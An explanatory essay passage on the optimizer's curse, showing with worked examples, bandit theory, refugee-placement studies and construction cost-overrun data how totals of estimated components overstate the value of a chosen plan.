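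When half of the variance is at supplier level and half is in the individual pitches, the supplier level accounts for half of the optimism on average, so the new total is about £9,420. The baker might reasonably think she has corrected the problem because this is £1,920 less than the first total, but it is still £1,920 too high.

| Source of the errors | Average optimism | Spread | Average optimism after re-estimating |
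|---|---|---|---|
| Own errors only | 38.5 | 2.9 | 0 |
| One-fifth common, the rest own | 34.4 | 11.5 | 0 |
| Half supplier, half own | 38.5 | about 8 | 19.2 |
| Supplier errors only | 38.5 | 14.7 | 38.5 |

The zero in the row with a common error is an average over many possible price lists, but any mistake in the baker's own list stays in her new total.

Agreement between repeated estimates is therefore only limited evidence of accuracy. This matters for research on whether people judge better when they split a problem into parts. In *Random Error in Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, Ravinder and Kleinmuntz (1991) studied how random inconsistency in the separate judgements carries through to their total, and worked out conditions under which that total is more consistent than a single overall judgement. An earlier paper, *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained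 Through Decomposition*, did similar work on probabilities judged in parts.

Cho (1992) tested the idea in *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation* by asking people to rate six hypothetical jobs twice, two weeks apart. Each time, they rated the jobs in four ways, ranging from a single overall score to separate scores on twelve specific attributes. The more attributes they used, the less their scores changed between sessions, though each further increase in detail helped less. The correlation between the two sets of scores did not improve significantly, and Cho concluded that splitting the problem may not make people's ranking of the jobs more consistent. Scores averaged over many attributes tend to lie closer together, so they can change less without the order becoming more stable.

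Ravinder (1992), in *Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, also found that splitting the problem improved people's judgements, but that the number of attributes made no significant difference to the amount of random error. The two studies may have reached different results because they used different tasks. Neither kind of test would detect someone who overrates every well-paid job, because they would do so again two weeks later.

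The baker could use different sources instead of repeating the same one, but this helps only if their errors really are different. Ihsine and Ihsine (2026), in *Governed Human–AI Prioritization Under Uncertainty*, simulated four estimators of the effort that software tasks require, such as a human expert and an AI system. They combined the four estimates, giving more weight to estimators with smaller past errors. When the errors were independent, the combined estimate's average error was 42.2 per cent smaller than the best single estimator's. The advantage fell to 4.4 per cent when the correlation between the errors was 0.6, and at 0.8 the combined estimate was worse than the best estimator alone. The weights reflected each estimator's accuracy, but not how closely its errors were correlated with the others'. When the weights were instead fitted to the errors of all four together, the combined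 estimate remained slightly more accurate than the best single estimator.

### Telling a good supplier from an overestimated one

Suppose the baker's estimates for one supplier, Ashdown, average £500 a day, when £300 is normal. Ashdown's pitches may really be worth £500, or they may be worth £300 with a group error of £200, or anything in between. Each estimate includes both the supplier's true value and the group error, and she sees only their sum. If the true value were £50 lower and the group error £50 higher, her estimates would be the same. Estimating another hundred of Ashdown's pitches would let her measure the sum very precisely, but she still couldn't work out how much of it was error.

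She can still shrink the estimate if she knows how much suppliers typically differ and how large her group errors typically are. If both have a spread of £100, she moves halfway from £500 to £300 and values Ashdown at £400. But she cannot learn these two spreads from her estimates. A group error stays the same when she repeats a measurement, so subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the estimates, as with the 100 components, would leave it in as if it were a real difference between suppliers.

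A few days of actual trading give her the missing information. Suppose a second supplier, Birling, has estimates that average £440, which she shrinks to £370. She trades for four days with each supplier. Takings vary from day to day with a spread of £100, so a four-day average has a spread of £50, or a variance of 2,500. The shrunk values have a variance of 5,000. Weighting the two sources by their precision gives the takings two-thirds of the weight:

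| | Average estimate | Shrunk value | Average takings over four days | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashdown | £500 | £400 | £340 | £360 |
| Birling | £440 | £370 | £400 | £390 |

Birling now ranks first, whereas shrinkage alone had left the order unchanged.

The baker can apply what she has learned to pitches she hasn't tried. Suppose she estimated Ashdown's December pitch at £560, which is £60 above Ashdown's average. The group error cancels when she compares two of Ashdown's pitches, so the £60 reflects only real differences between the pitches and the errors specific to each pitch. If these have equal spreads, she keeps half of the £60 and adds it to Ashdown's adjusted average, which values the December pitch at £360 + £30 = £390. In this method, called *hierarchical shrinkage*, she adjusts the supplier's average and the pitch's difference from that average by different proportions.

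With trials at all ten suppliers, she can also estimate how large the shared errors tend to be. For each supplier, she subtracts the average takings from the average estimate. The average of the ten gaps is her estimate of the common error. To estimate the variance of the group errors, she takes the variance of the gaps and subtracts the part that comes from day-to-day takings. If the gaps have a variance of 12,500 and that part is 2,500, the result is 10,000, which is a spread of £100. With only ten suppliers, even a long trial at each would leave this variance uncertain by nearly half its size.

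These calculations become less reliable if she tries only the suppliers that look best. Their group errors are probably positive, so their average gap would suggest a common error even if there were none. She would also rarely discover that she had underestimated a supplier unless she spent some days at markets that currently look worse.

### What independence is worth to a learner

Mathematicians study this trade-off in problems called *combinatorial semi-bandits*. In each round, a learner chooses a plan, receives its total value, and sees the outcome of each component in the plan but not of those left out. The learner's regret is the total true value lost over all rounds by not choosing the best plan. Correlation here is between the outcomes of different components in the same round. If the learner averages outcomes from the same rounds, the errors in those averages are also correlated,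 but unlike the bias from a brochure, they shrink as the rounds accumulate.

A van driver can reach a market by ten separate routes, each with 25 streets, and records the delay on every street. One route is the quickest on average, and each of the others takes Δ longer. The number of trips needed to rule out a slower route is proportional to V/Δ², where V is the variance of its total time, and each such trip loses Δ. The total time lost on each slower route, or regret, is therefore proportional to V/Δ. If the delays on different streets are independent and each has variance σ², V is 25σ². If all the streets on a route instead share the same delay on any given trip, V is 625σ² and the regret is 25 times as large.

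*Tight Regret Bounds for Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (Kveton, Ashkan and colleagues, 2014) uses routes like these to show that, if the components can be correlated in any way, the lowest regret a learner can guarantee grows in proportion to the number of components in a plan times the total number available. The paper also proves that a simple method achieves this, up to a constant factor. The learner adds a margin to each component's average outcome, with larger margins for components it has seen less often, and then chooses the plan with the highest total.

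Combes, Talebi and colleagues (2015), in *Combinatorial Bandits Revisited*, found that a learner can do better if it knows that the components are independent. Adding up 25 equal margins gives 25 times the margin of one component, which allows for all 25 averages being wrong in the same direction. With independent errors, five times is enough, because the squares of the margins add up instead. The learner then wastes fewer rounds on plans that are probably worse. For plans with m components, this reduced the best known guarantee on regret by a factor of √m.

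Degenne and Perchet (2016), in *Combinatorial semi-bandit with known covariance*, covered the cases in between. They proved that if correlations can be as high as γ, there are problems in which regret is at least proportional to 1 + γ(m − 1), the same factor by which correlation increases the variance of a fixed plan. For routes of 25 streets, this factor is 1 for independent delays, 5.8 for a correlation of 0.2 and 25 for identical delays. In their simulations with five routes, the regret of their method rose linearly with γ, as the formula predicts. They also further tightened the regret guarantee for independent components, which grows only with the square of the logarithm of m.

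These factors apply when components come in fixed bundles, such as routes. Kveton and colleagues point out that the extra factor of m disappears for a class of problems called matroids, which includes choosing one candidate freely for each slot. The baker can compare the ten pitches for a Saturday without knowing anything about Sunday, so correlation between the two days doesn't make either comparison harder.

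Degenne and Perchet's method requires limits on how strongly the components may be correlated, which a learner often won't know. The method uses each of those limits separately, but its regret guarantee depends only on the largest one. *Covariance-adapting algorithm for semi-bandits with application to sparse outcomes* (Perrault, Perchet and Valko, 2026, first released in 2020) gives the example of shoppers who tend to buy books and CDs together. If 24 products form 12 such pairs, with perfect correlation within each pair and none between pairs, the variance of the total is only twice what it would be if the products were independent. Applying the largest correlation to all the products would make the variance 24 times that of independent products. Perrault and colleagues prove a lower limit on regret that uses the actual variance of each plan's total, and their algorithm estimates the correlations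 as it learns.

In *Towards Efficient and Optimal Covariance-Adaptive Algorithms for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits*, Zhou, Gaillard and colleagues (2024) improved the guarantee for cases in which some plans are almost as good as the best one. They also note that Degenne and Perchet overlooked a term that weakens the earlier result in those cases. The new algorithm estimates the correlation between two components from the rounds in which it chose both. If the components are independent, its guarantee is better than the one for arbitrary correlation by a factor of at least √m, or five for 25 components, and the algorithm doesn't need to know in advance that they are independent. The algorithm ignores negative correlations, although using them could in principle make learning even faster.

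Taking advantage of independent errors can make each choice much harder to compute. A learner that adds a separate margin to each component can find the best plan with the same search it would use for ordinary estimates. But a margin for the whole plan contains a square root of a sum, so the value of adding one street depends on which others are already in the route. *Statistically Efficient, Polynomial Time Algorithms for Combinatorial Semi Bandits* (2020) notes that the method of Combes and colleagues has to solve an NP-hard problem in every round, meaning one for which no known algorithm is fast in all cases. Kim, Vojnović and Oh (2025), in *Oracle-Efficient Combinatorial Semi-Bandits*, reduce the computation by searching less often. Their algorithms, which also learn the correlations, keep using the same plan until they have enough new data to justify another search. The number of searches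 grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, or more slowly.

Learning can also be faster if the true values of the components are similar within groups, as with the baker's suppliers. Kakaria and colleagues prove that if d components fall into K groups and the members of each group are nearly identical, the guarantee on regret improves by a factor of about √(d/K). But the advantage is temporary, because a learner eventually has enough data on each component to do without the group. In their main setting, with 50 components and a correlation of 0.7 within groups, they calculate that most of the advantage is gone within 150 rounds.

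They also asked a language model to sort components into groups, and used those groups to correlate the random noise in their algorithm. This reduced regret by 19 per cent on artificial problems and by 41 per cent on a set of 200 real news articles. In further tests on the artificial problems, however, random groups and correct groups both reduced regret by about 14 per cent, and making the noise smaller without any groups reduced it by 27 per cent. Correlated noise partly cancels when the algorithm compares components, so on those problems it had helped mainly by making the algorithm experiment less.

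## Placing refugees by adding up predicted employment

Resettlement agencies in the United States choose a city for each refugee before the refugee arrives and without an interview. Ninety days after arrival, the agency must report whether the refugee has found work. In 2017 one agency, HIAS, began matching refugees to cities with a program called Annie MOORE, which *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (2021) describes and extends. The program takes a predicted chance of employment for each refugee in each city and searches for the plan with the highest total. According to *Human-Centric Decision Support Tools* (2021), this total is the expected number of refugees who will find work, and staff can still change the plan by hand.

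Each assignment of a refugee to a city is a component, and its estimated value is the predicted probability that the refugee will find work there. If the predictions for 1,000 assignments average 0.4, the estimated plan value is 400 jobs.

### The assignment problem

Suppose there are N refugees and L cities, and city t has room for c_t people. Let p_it be the predicted probability that refugee i finds work in city t. Let π_it be 1 if the plan sends refugee i to city t, and 0 if it doesn't. In the version that Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, set out, the planner chooses the values of π_it to

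maximise Σ_i Σ_t p_it π_it

subject to three conditions:

- Σ_t π_it = 1 for every refugee, so each one goes to exactly one city;
- Σ_i π_it ≤ c_t for every city, so no city receives more people than it has room for;
- every π_it is 0 or 1, which makes this an integer program.

When every city is full, many prediction errors have no effect on the choice. Suppose two refugees, Leila and Samir, need places in two cities with one place each, and their true chances of finding work are as follows:

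| | Weston | Easton |
|---|---|---|
| Leila | 50% | 30% |
| Samir | 40% | 20% |

Both possible plans are worth 0.7 jobs. If the planner overestimates both refugees' chances in Weston by 10 points, both plans look worth 0.8. The same happens if she overestimates Leila's chances by 10 points in both cities. But if she overestimates only Leila's chances in Weston, she chooses to send Leila there, and her predicted total is 0.1 too high. If she underestimates Leila's chances in Weston by the same amount, she chooses the other plan, and her predicted total is correct.

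A real gain, like this error, depends on the combination of person and city. It requires some people to do better in some cities than their own general prospects and the city's would suggest. In Switzerland, for example, speaking French helps African refugees more in French-speaking cantons than in German-speaking ones. The planner has to estimate the effects of many such combinations, often from very few past refugees.

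### Gains estimated from past records

The Swiss example comes from *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2018), which proposed placing refugees this way. They fitted a separate model for each location, using the backgrounds and employment records of refugees who had gone there. An error in one city's model affects the predictions for every refugee with a similar background, so it is a group error, like the baker's misjudgement of a supplier.

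Families have to stay together, so the researchers combined the predictions for each family into a single score, preferably the chance that at least one member would find work. If two adults have chances of 30 and 40 per cent in a city, the score is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58. This calculation assumes that the two outcomes are independent, but a local factory closure could reduce both adults' chances at once. The researchers also tried scores that don't need this assumption, such as the average of the family members' chances. They then searched for the assignment with the highest average score, sending each location only as many families as it had actually received.

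They tested the method on past arrivals in two countries:

| | United States | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age refugees in the data | 33,782 | 22,159 |
| Refugees in the test group | 919 | 888 |
| Outcome | Employment after 90 days | Employment at the end of the third calendar year |
| Rate under actual placement | 34% | 15% |
| Predicted rate under the new plan | 48% | 26% |
| Relative gain | 41% | 73% |

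For the American test group, the gain would mean roughly 130 more people in work. The models' training data included none of the test refugees. But nobody can observe how a refugee would have fared in a city where they never lived, so the researchers estimated the new plan's value with the same predictions they had used to choose it. They noted that they had not tested the method on new arrivals and that a randomised trial would be the ideal test.

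*Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement* (Trapp, Teytelboym and colleagues, 2018) described the methods behind Annie. The journal version, published in 2021, estimated the improvement in early employment at 22 to 38 per cent, also from past records. The researchers predicted employment with a single regression covering all cities. They checked the result by revaluing their plan with models fitted to resampled versions of the same data.

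Later work often also relied on such predictions. *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing* (2020) studies how to place families as they arrive without using up places that later families may need. It takes the predicted employment scores as given and compares assignment methods by those scores.

### Why an accurate model can overvalue its plan

In February 2026 Bastani and colleagues argued that these evaluations could report large gains where none existed. They call the problem the winner's curse, meaning the optimizer's curse. To find out how common the practice was, they searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* by keyword and found 875 papers. A language model narrowed these to 111 using titles and abstracts. The researchers read those and kept 55 that estimated a model from data, used it to improve a decision and reported the size of the improvement.

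Of the 55 papers, 53 valued the new decisions with a model's predictions, and 35 of those used exactly the model used to choose them. Many gave no justification. Twenty-five papers cited the model's accuracy, and 19 cited its stability when the data changed slightly. Nine reported confidence intervals, but none accounted for the search for the best decisions. The sample includes only papers from one journal that advertised an improvement in their abstracts, so the practice may be less common elsewhere.

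The bias in such an evaluation has a simple formula. Let R(x, t) be the model's residual for a refugee with background x in city t, meaning the predicted probability of employment minus the true one. If the plan sends refugee i to city g_i, then

bias in the predicted employment rate = average of R(x_i, g_i) over all refugees.

Multiplying this average by the number of refugees gives the plan's optimism. If a plan assigns cities at random, the average weights each city's residual by the probability that the refugee is sent there. The residuals can average zero over all past placements and still be positive on average over the placements the search picks. Testing the model on past placements measures only the first average.

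Some of this bias may come from a model that is too simple. In one of Bastani and colleagues' examples, a planner chooses a level of treatment between 0 and 1. Suppose the benefit rises steadily to a level of 0.99 and then falls to zero at 1. A straight line fits this very well, with a typical error of about 6 per cent of the maximum benefit. But the line is highest at 1, so the planner chooses that level, expects 99.5 per cent of the maximum and gets nothing. More data would give her almost the same line.

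### An example with the right kind of model

A model can also be biased when its form is correct. Bastani and colleagues show this with two cities, A and B, and one measured trait x, which could be education. The trait has a mean of zero and a spread of 1. A refugee's outcome is bx plus random noise in either city, where b is a positive number, so no plan can improve the average. The planner fits the model

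predicted outcome = β₁t + β₂x + β₃tx,

where t is 0 for city A and 1 for city B. The true values of the three coefficients are 0, b and 0.

In the past, nearly all refugees went to city B, so t is almost always 1 in the data, and x and tx are almost identical. The planner can tell that β₂ and β₃ add up to b, but has very little evidence on how to divide b between them. She uses ridge regression, which fits the data while keeping the sum of the squared coefficients small. That sum is b²/2 if each coefficient gets b/2, and b² if one gets all of b. If the penalty on large coefficients is strong enough compared with the evidence from city A, ridge regression divides b almost equally.

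In city B, the two halves add up to the correct prediction, bx. In city A, tx is zero, so the prediction is only bx/2. If b is 1, a refugee with x = −1 has an expected outcome of −1 in both cities, but the planner predicts −0.5 in city A. She therefore sends everyone with a negative x to city A. Averaged over all refugees, her overestimate is

b/(2√(2π)) ≈ 0.20b.

For 1,000 refugees, the total is too high by about 200b, although the plan achieves nothing.

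A test on past refugees would hardly detect the error. If one in a hundred had gone to city A, the model's typical error over the whole group would be only about 0.05b. Bastani and colleagues prove that as the dataset grows and the share of refugees in city A shrinks, this error can shrink towards zero while the optimism stays above about 0.13b. If that share stayed fixed, enough data would give the correct coefficients. Ridge regression is a kind of shrinkage, but here it pulls coefficients towards zero without a prior that matches the true ones.

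### A simulation in which no placement could help

Bastani and colleagues also built an artificial version of the American placement problem. They drew refugees' characteristics from the distributions that Bansak and colleagues had published in 2018 and assigned past refugees at random to 43 cities. Each person's chance of employment was

½ × (effect of the person's characteristics) + ½ × (effect of the city).

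As in the example of Leila and Samir, no person gained more than another from a particular city, so when all cities are full, every plan has the same expected number of jobs.

The researchers trained each model on 33,000 refugees, used it to place 1,000 others, and compared the employment rate it predicted for the plan with those refugees' rate under random placement. They evaluated 250 plans for each type of model. With boosted trees like those in the 2018 study, the predicted gain was around 60 per cent. If the rate under random placement were near the real test group's 34 per cent, that would be about 200 spurious jobs per 1,000 refugees.

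Fairly small errors in single predictions can produce a total this wrong. The highest of 43 independent standard normal errors averages about 2.2, so if every refugee could go to any city, errors with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points would add 200 jobs to the total. With limited places in each city, the errors would have to be larger. Because each refugee either finds a job or doesn't, even a perfect model would miss individual outcomes by a wide margin, and errors of 9 points would raise its mean squared error by only about 4 per cent.

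The simulation shows that this kind of evaluation can produce a large estimated gain when the true gain is zero. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the real placements were useless.

### Splitting and resampling the data

Sample splitting, like cross-validation, removes the optimism that comes from random errors. The planner divides the past records in two, chooses a plan with a model fitted to one half, and values it with a model fitted to the other half. But if both models have the same bias, the plan will still tend to include placements that both overestimate.

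In the ridge example, both halves of the data contain very few refugees from city A. Both models divide b equally, so both overvalue the plan by about 0.20b. The baker had the same problem when she reread her suppliers' brochures. The planner's two models make the same error because they share a fitting method and the same gaps in past placements, and using different refugees changes neither. Only four of the 53 papers in the survey fitted a model for the evaluation on separate data, and even those four could have reported spurious gains for this reason.

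Bootstrapping creates new datasets by drawing records at random from the original one, with some records appearing several times and others not at all. A typical bootstrap dataset contains about 63 per cent of the original records. In the simulation, Bastani and colleagues fitted models to 250 bootstrap datasets and used them to value a plan that the original model had chosen. The results depended on the type of model:

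| Type of model | Bias when the original model valued the plan | Bias when bootstrap models valued it |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO regression | Moderate | At least as large |
| Boosted trees | Extreme, around 60 per cent | Smaller but still large |
| Honest random forests | Moderate | Mostly gone in this simulation |

The LASSO model was a single regression that covered all cities and set many of its coefficients to exactly zero. It could not represent the complicated way background affected employment in the simulation. It was also very stable, so the bootstrap models made nearly the same mistakes as the original. A planner might take their close agreement as a sign of accuracy.

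Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They can fit complicated patterns, but also chance results. Suppose three refugees from one country all happened to find jobs in a small city. The original model might fit this as a real advantage of the city, and many bootstrap datasets would include some of those three people. Bootstrapping removed part of this error because the datasets differed, but the rest remained because they shared records.

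Honest random forests average many trees, using one set of records to shape each tree and another to calculate its predictions. This limits how much one lucky result can affect a prediction, and bootstrapping removed most of the remaining bias. But in other versions of the simulation, bootstrapped forests greatly overestimated or underestimated the value of plans. Bastani and colleagues therefore warn against treating any of the three types as the safe choice.

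### Using only placements that really happened

Inverse probability weighting (IPW) estimates a plan's value from real outcomes instead of predictions. It requires past placements that were random, or at least unrelated to any unrecorded factor that affects employment. Some refugees will then have gone, by chance, to the city that the new plan would choose for them. The planner averages only those refugees' outcomes, weighting each by 1 divided by the probability of that placement. A match in a city that received 1 per cent of refugees therefore counts ten times as much as a match in a city that received 10 per cent.

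If these outcomes weren't used to choose the plan, errors in them cannot have influenced the choice. But very few refugees count toward the estimate. With 43 cities, each filled in its historical proportion, 1,000 refugees provide about as much information as 23 who all followed the plan. At an employment rate of about one third, the standard error is around 10 percentage points. In the simulation, the IPW estimates were right on average but varied too much to be useful.

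Augmented inverse probability weighting, or AIPW, starts with the model's predictions and uses the matching refugees to correct them. For each refugee, the planner calculates

predicted chance in the planned city + (match ÷ q) × (real outcome − predicted chance),

where match is 1 if the refugee really went to the planned city and 0 otherwise, and q is the probability of that placement. She then averages the results. If matching refugees find work less often than predicted, the correction lowers the estimate. It is, in effect, an estimate of the bias in Bastani and colleagues' formula. The method works in large samples if either the placement probabilities or the model's predictions are correct.

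Bastani and colleagues had sent their criticism to both refugee research groups before publishing it. In May 2026 Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, replied by applying both methods to the American records. They used the original models and assignments from the 2018 study, with test refugees from a full year. The real employment rate of this group was 33.7 per cent, and the estimated gains were as follows:

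| Method | Gain in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own predictions | 13.2 | Not given |
| IPW | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| AIPW | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
| AIPW with local probabilities | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 |

The last method replaces each city's overall probability with the share of refugees chosen for that city who had really gone there.

Bansak and colleagues concluded that the winner's curse had not caused their original results. The estimates agree reasonably well but are too imprecise to establish this. The AIPW estimate of the optimism is 13.2 − 9.6 = 3.6 points, with an interval from about −10 to 18, which includes both zero and the full 13.2 points. Using local probabilities narrows the interval to about −7 to 12, which would leave at least a small real gain.

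The researchers repeated the analysis with changes such as newer data, different models, and small cities pooled into one. Across ten analyses, the IPW estimates ranged from 1.6 to 20.7 points. Six of the ten IPW intervals excluded zero, as did all ten intervals from AIPW with local probabilities. But the ten analyses used two overlapping sets of refugees, so a lucky group of matches could have raised several estimates at once.

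Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models may have avoided the bias because their predictions were conservative. Boosted trees limit the influence of each tree, which can pull high predictions towards the average and understate the benefit of the best placements. For the newer data, the team used Bayesian models, which protect against the optimizer's curse if their prior is reasonable. This explanation is plausible, but boosted trees of the same general type still produced a spurious gain of 60 per cent in the simulation. Whether such a model's predictions are conservative enough depends on its settings and the data.

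Neither IPW nor AIPW can estimate what happens when many similar refugees move to one city and compete for the same jobs. Past refugees were more spread out, and both methods assume that one person's placement doesn't affect another's outcome.

### Choosing a plan that is easier to check

An earlier paper, *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025), suggests choosing the plan with its later evaluation in mind. It considers two goals together, the expected gain and the expected z-score, which is the expected gain divided by the standard error of the IPW estimate. A high expected z-score means that the test is likely to confirm the gain if the predictions behind it are right.

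The plan with the highest expected gain usually assigns each refugee to one city with certainty, so few past placements match it. The plan with the highest z-score stays close to past practice and changes only the probabilities. For example, it might double the chance that refugees in one group go to a certain city, from 1 in 43 to 2 in 43, and slightly reduce their chance of going to each other city. IPW can then use every past refugee in that group, with a weight of 2 for those who went to the favoured city and slightly less than 1 for the others.

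The paper shows how to calculate a range of compromises between these two plans, in which any increase in expected gain lowers the expected z-score. It also shows that the best achievable z-score rises with the number of refugees, while the z-score of the plan with the highest expected gain can fall. An agency that used this method would probably give up some employment in exchange for better evidence that its plan worked.

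### The Swiss trial

A randomised trial can measure the gain without relying on predictions or past placements. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues reported the first such trial of refugee matching in September 2026, in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*. They ran it with the Swiss State Secretariat for Migration, which places refugees in the country's 26 cantons.

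Between January 2020 and June 2023, a computer assigned each eligible case, meaning a person or family, to one of two groups with equal probability. Placement officers received the matching algorithm's recommended canton for one group and, for the other, a canton drawn at random from those with available places, much as in the usual Swiss procedure. The recommendations looked the same, and neither officers nor refugees knew which method had produced them. Officers followed about 97 per cent of recommendations in both groups.

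The two groups had separate but identical sets of places, divided by canton and by refugees' origin. The algorithm therefore couldn't raise employment by sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs or by taking places from the other group. Any gain had to come from better matches between people and cantons.

The main analysis covered 2,000 cases with 2,156 adults. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the trial began but before they received any employment data. Their main outcome was the share of months in which adults had work during their first three years. In the control group, this averaged 22.3 per cent. Algorithmic recommendations raised it by 2.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 4.33), or a little more than three extra weeks of work per adult over three years. When the researchers counted each adult separately instead of averaging within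 cases, the estimate was 1.95 points, with an interval from −0.10 to 4.01.

The difference between the groups grew with time. In the 36th month, at least one adult had work in 47.7 per cent of control cases, and the algorithm raised this share by 5.2 percentage points, with an interval from 1.1 to 9.2. For refugees placed in 2022 and 2023, the share of months worked was 3.9 percentage points higher than in the control group, while the effect for those placed in 2020 and 2021 was close to zero. The researchers had not planned to compare these two periods, although they had warned that the pandemic might make predictions from older data less reliable.

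The pandemic gave the predictions a common source of error. The first models were trained on data from when restaurants and hotels, where many refugees find their first jobs, were open. The algorithm placed the 2020 and 2021 arrivals in cantons where their predicted employment was higher, but this did not increase their actual employment. Neither resampling the older records nor inverse probability weighting (IPW) would have revealed the problem.

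### Comparing predictions with the trial

The trial's results can be compared with two predictions:

| Prediction | Predicted gain | Measured gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 Swiss study: share of refugees in work after about three years | 11 points | 4.6 points | 0.8 to 8.5 |
| Algorithm used in the trial, 2022–2023 arrivals: share of months in work | 3.0 points | 3.9 points | 1.1 to 6.7 |

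The measured gain was less than half of what the 2018 study had predicted. The gap is wider in relative terms, with a predicted gain of 73 per cent and a measured gain of about 10 per cent, mostly because employment was much higher in the trial's control group than among the 2013 arrivals in the earlier study.

Optimism may explain part of the shortfall, but the two plans also differed. In the 2018 study, the researchers could place a whole year's arrivals together and send more people of one origin to cantons where that group did well. In the trial, the algorithm had to place cases one at a time and keep each origin group spread across the cantons. It also had less information about each refugee, and none about education or previous work. The trial can't show how much each difference mattered.

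The second comparison is fairer because the prediction and the measurement concern the same placements. The model slightly underestimated the gain. At the low end of the measured interval, the predicted gain of 3.0 points would be about 1.9 points too high, so at least a third of it was real. But this result applies only to the later arrivals, and the trial may have been an easy test for the model. There were few facts about each refugee and strict limits on where people could go, so the search had less opportunity to pick overestimated placements.

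The trial is good evidence that matching increases employment on average for Swiss placements, although the gain could be very small. Even a modest gain can be worthwhile when the software is cheap. The researchers estimate that it costs 50 Swiss francs per adult to run and benefits public finances by about 1,350 francs.

Bastani and colleagues' objection to the evaluation method still holds. If a method can produce an estimated 60 per cent gain from useless placements, its estimates provide little evidence by themselves, even if some of the placements it favours turn out to be useful. The evidence for the American programs, which work with different refugees, employers and placement rules, still comes only from past records.

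## Construction projects whose cost is a sum of estimated items

Construction gives a more direct test of totals that are added up from parts, because a project's final cost eventually appears in its accounts, while nobody can observe how a refugee would have fared in another city. Estimators list the items a project needs, such as excavation, steel and signalling, and add up their estimated costs. Each item is a component. A low cost makes a project look better, so its optimism is its actual cost minus its estimated cost, which the industry calls a *cost overrun*. An overrun also includes any bad luck during construction, which the component errors defined earlier leave out.

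Suppose a project has 400 items of equal cost, each with a typical error of 30 per cent. If the errors are independent and average zero, the typical error in the total is 30/√400 = 1.5 per cent, and an overrun of 10 per cent would almost never happen. Even with only ten such items, the typical error in the total would be below 10 per cent.

### What finished projects cost

Real projects miss their estimates by much more. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, collected data on 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth $90 billion in total. They compared each project's construction cost at completion with its budget when decision makers approved the project, both in constant prices. If that budget was missing, they used the nearest one available, usually a later one.

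| Type of project | Average overrun | Spread (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 45% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | 62 |
| Roads | 20% | 30 |
| All projects | 28% | 39 |

Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 per cent of projects, and overruns had not shrunk over 70 years. If each road estimate were the sum of 400 equal, independent items, the typical error on each item would have to be 600 per cent to produce the spread in road cost overruns.

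More recent data give a lower average. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, compared final costs with two late estimates for all 276 transport projects that Sweden finished between 2004 and 2022:

| Estimate | Average overrun | Median overrun | Spread (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last national plan before the go-ahead | 11% | 4% | 36 |
| Go-ahead decision | 4% | 1% | 22 |

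The estimates at the go-ahead decision were nearly right on average, but the spread of 22 points is still about 15 times what 400 independent items would produce.

Most of the cost increase came before projects were ready to start. Eliasson also followed 292 projects through successive national plans, which Sweden revises every four years. A project's estimated cost rose by almost 60 per cent on average between its first appearance in a plan and its readiness to start. The estimates for half of the projects rose by 20 per cent or less, so a minority with very large increases accounted for much of the average.

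### How analysts model correlation between items

Cost analysts often give each item a range of possible costs instead of a single figure. A computer draws one cost for each item, adds them up, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a range for the total. If it draws each item's cost independently, high and low costs mostly cancel, and the range for the total is narrow.

Stephen Book, an American cost analyst, argued that this range is misleading because costs tend to rise together. His *Critical Cost Issues for Ground Systems* (2004) gives examples from satellite programmes. Solving a problem with a radar can make it heavier, which raises the cost of the platform and the power supply. If one part is late, the people working on other parts stay on the payroll longer.

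Suppose a bridge has 100 items, each with an expected cost of £1 million and a spread of £300,000. The expected total is £100 million whatever the correlation. Using the variance formula from the first section, and assuming that the total is normally distributed, the results are:

| Correlation between items | Spread of total | Range containing 80% of outcomes | 80th percentile | Chance of exceeding £102.5m |
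|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £3.0m | £96m to £104m | £102.5m | 20% |
| 0.2 | £13.7m | £82m to £118m | £111.5m | 43% |
| 0.3 | £16.6m | £79m to £121m | £114.0m | 44% |
| 0.63 | £23.9m | £69m to £131m | £120.1m | 46% |

A planner who assumes that the errors in the items are independent might set a budget of £102.5 million and expect a 20 per cent chance of exceeding it. If the true correlation between the errors is 0.2, the chance is 43 per cent, because the spread she predicted is 78 per cent smaller than the true spread.

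Analysts rarely have enough data to measure every correlation, so they often use a default. Smart (2014), in *Robust Default Correlation for Cost Risk Analysis*, traces the common choice of 0.2 to a 1999 talk by Book, who had plotted how much assuming zero correlation understates the spread. The curve rises steeply up to a correlation of about 0.2 and then flattens, so a default of 0.2 removes most of the error. But if the true correlation is 0.6, a planner with 100 items who assumes 0.2 still understates the spread by about 40 per cent.

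Smart looked for the default correlation that would do the least harm if the true correlation were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The answer was about 0.25 when Smart measured the error as a share of the true spread, and 0.63 as a share of the assumed spread. Smart recommends 0.63. How the error is measured matters so much because there is little evidence on the correlations. Three sets of measurements from spacecraft cost models average between 0.16 and 0.21, and the correlations for buildings or railways could be quite different.

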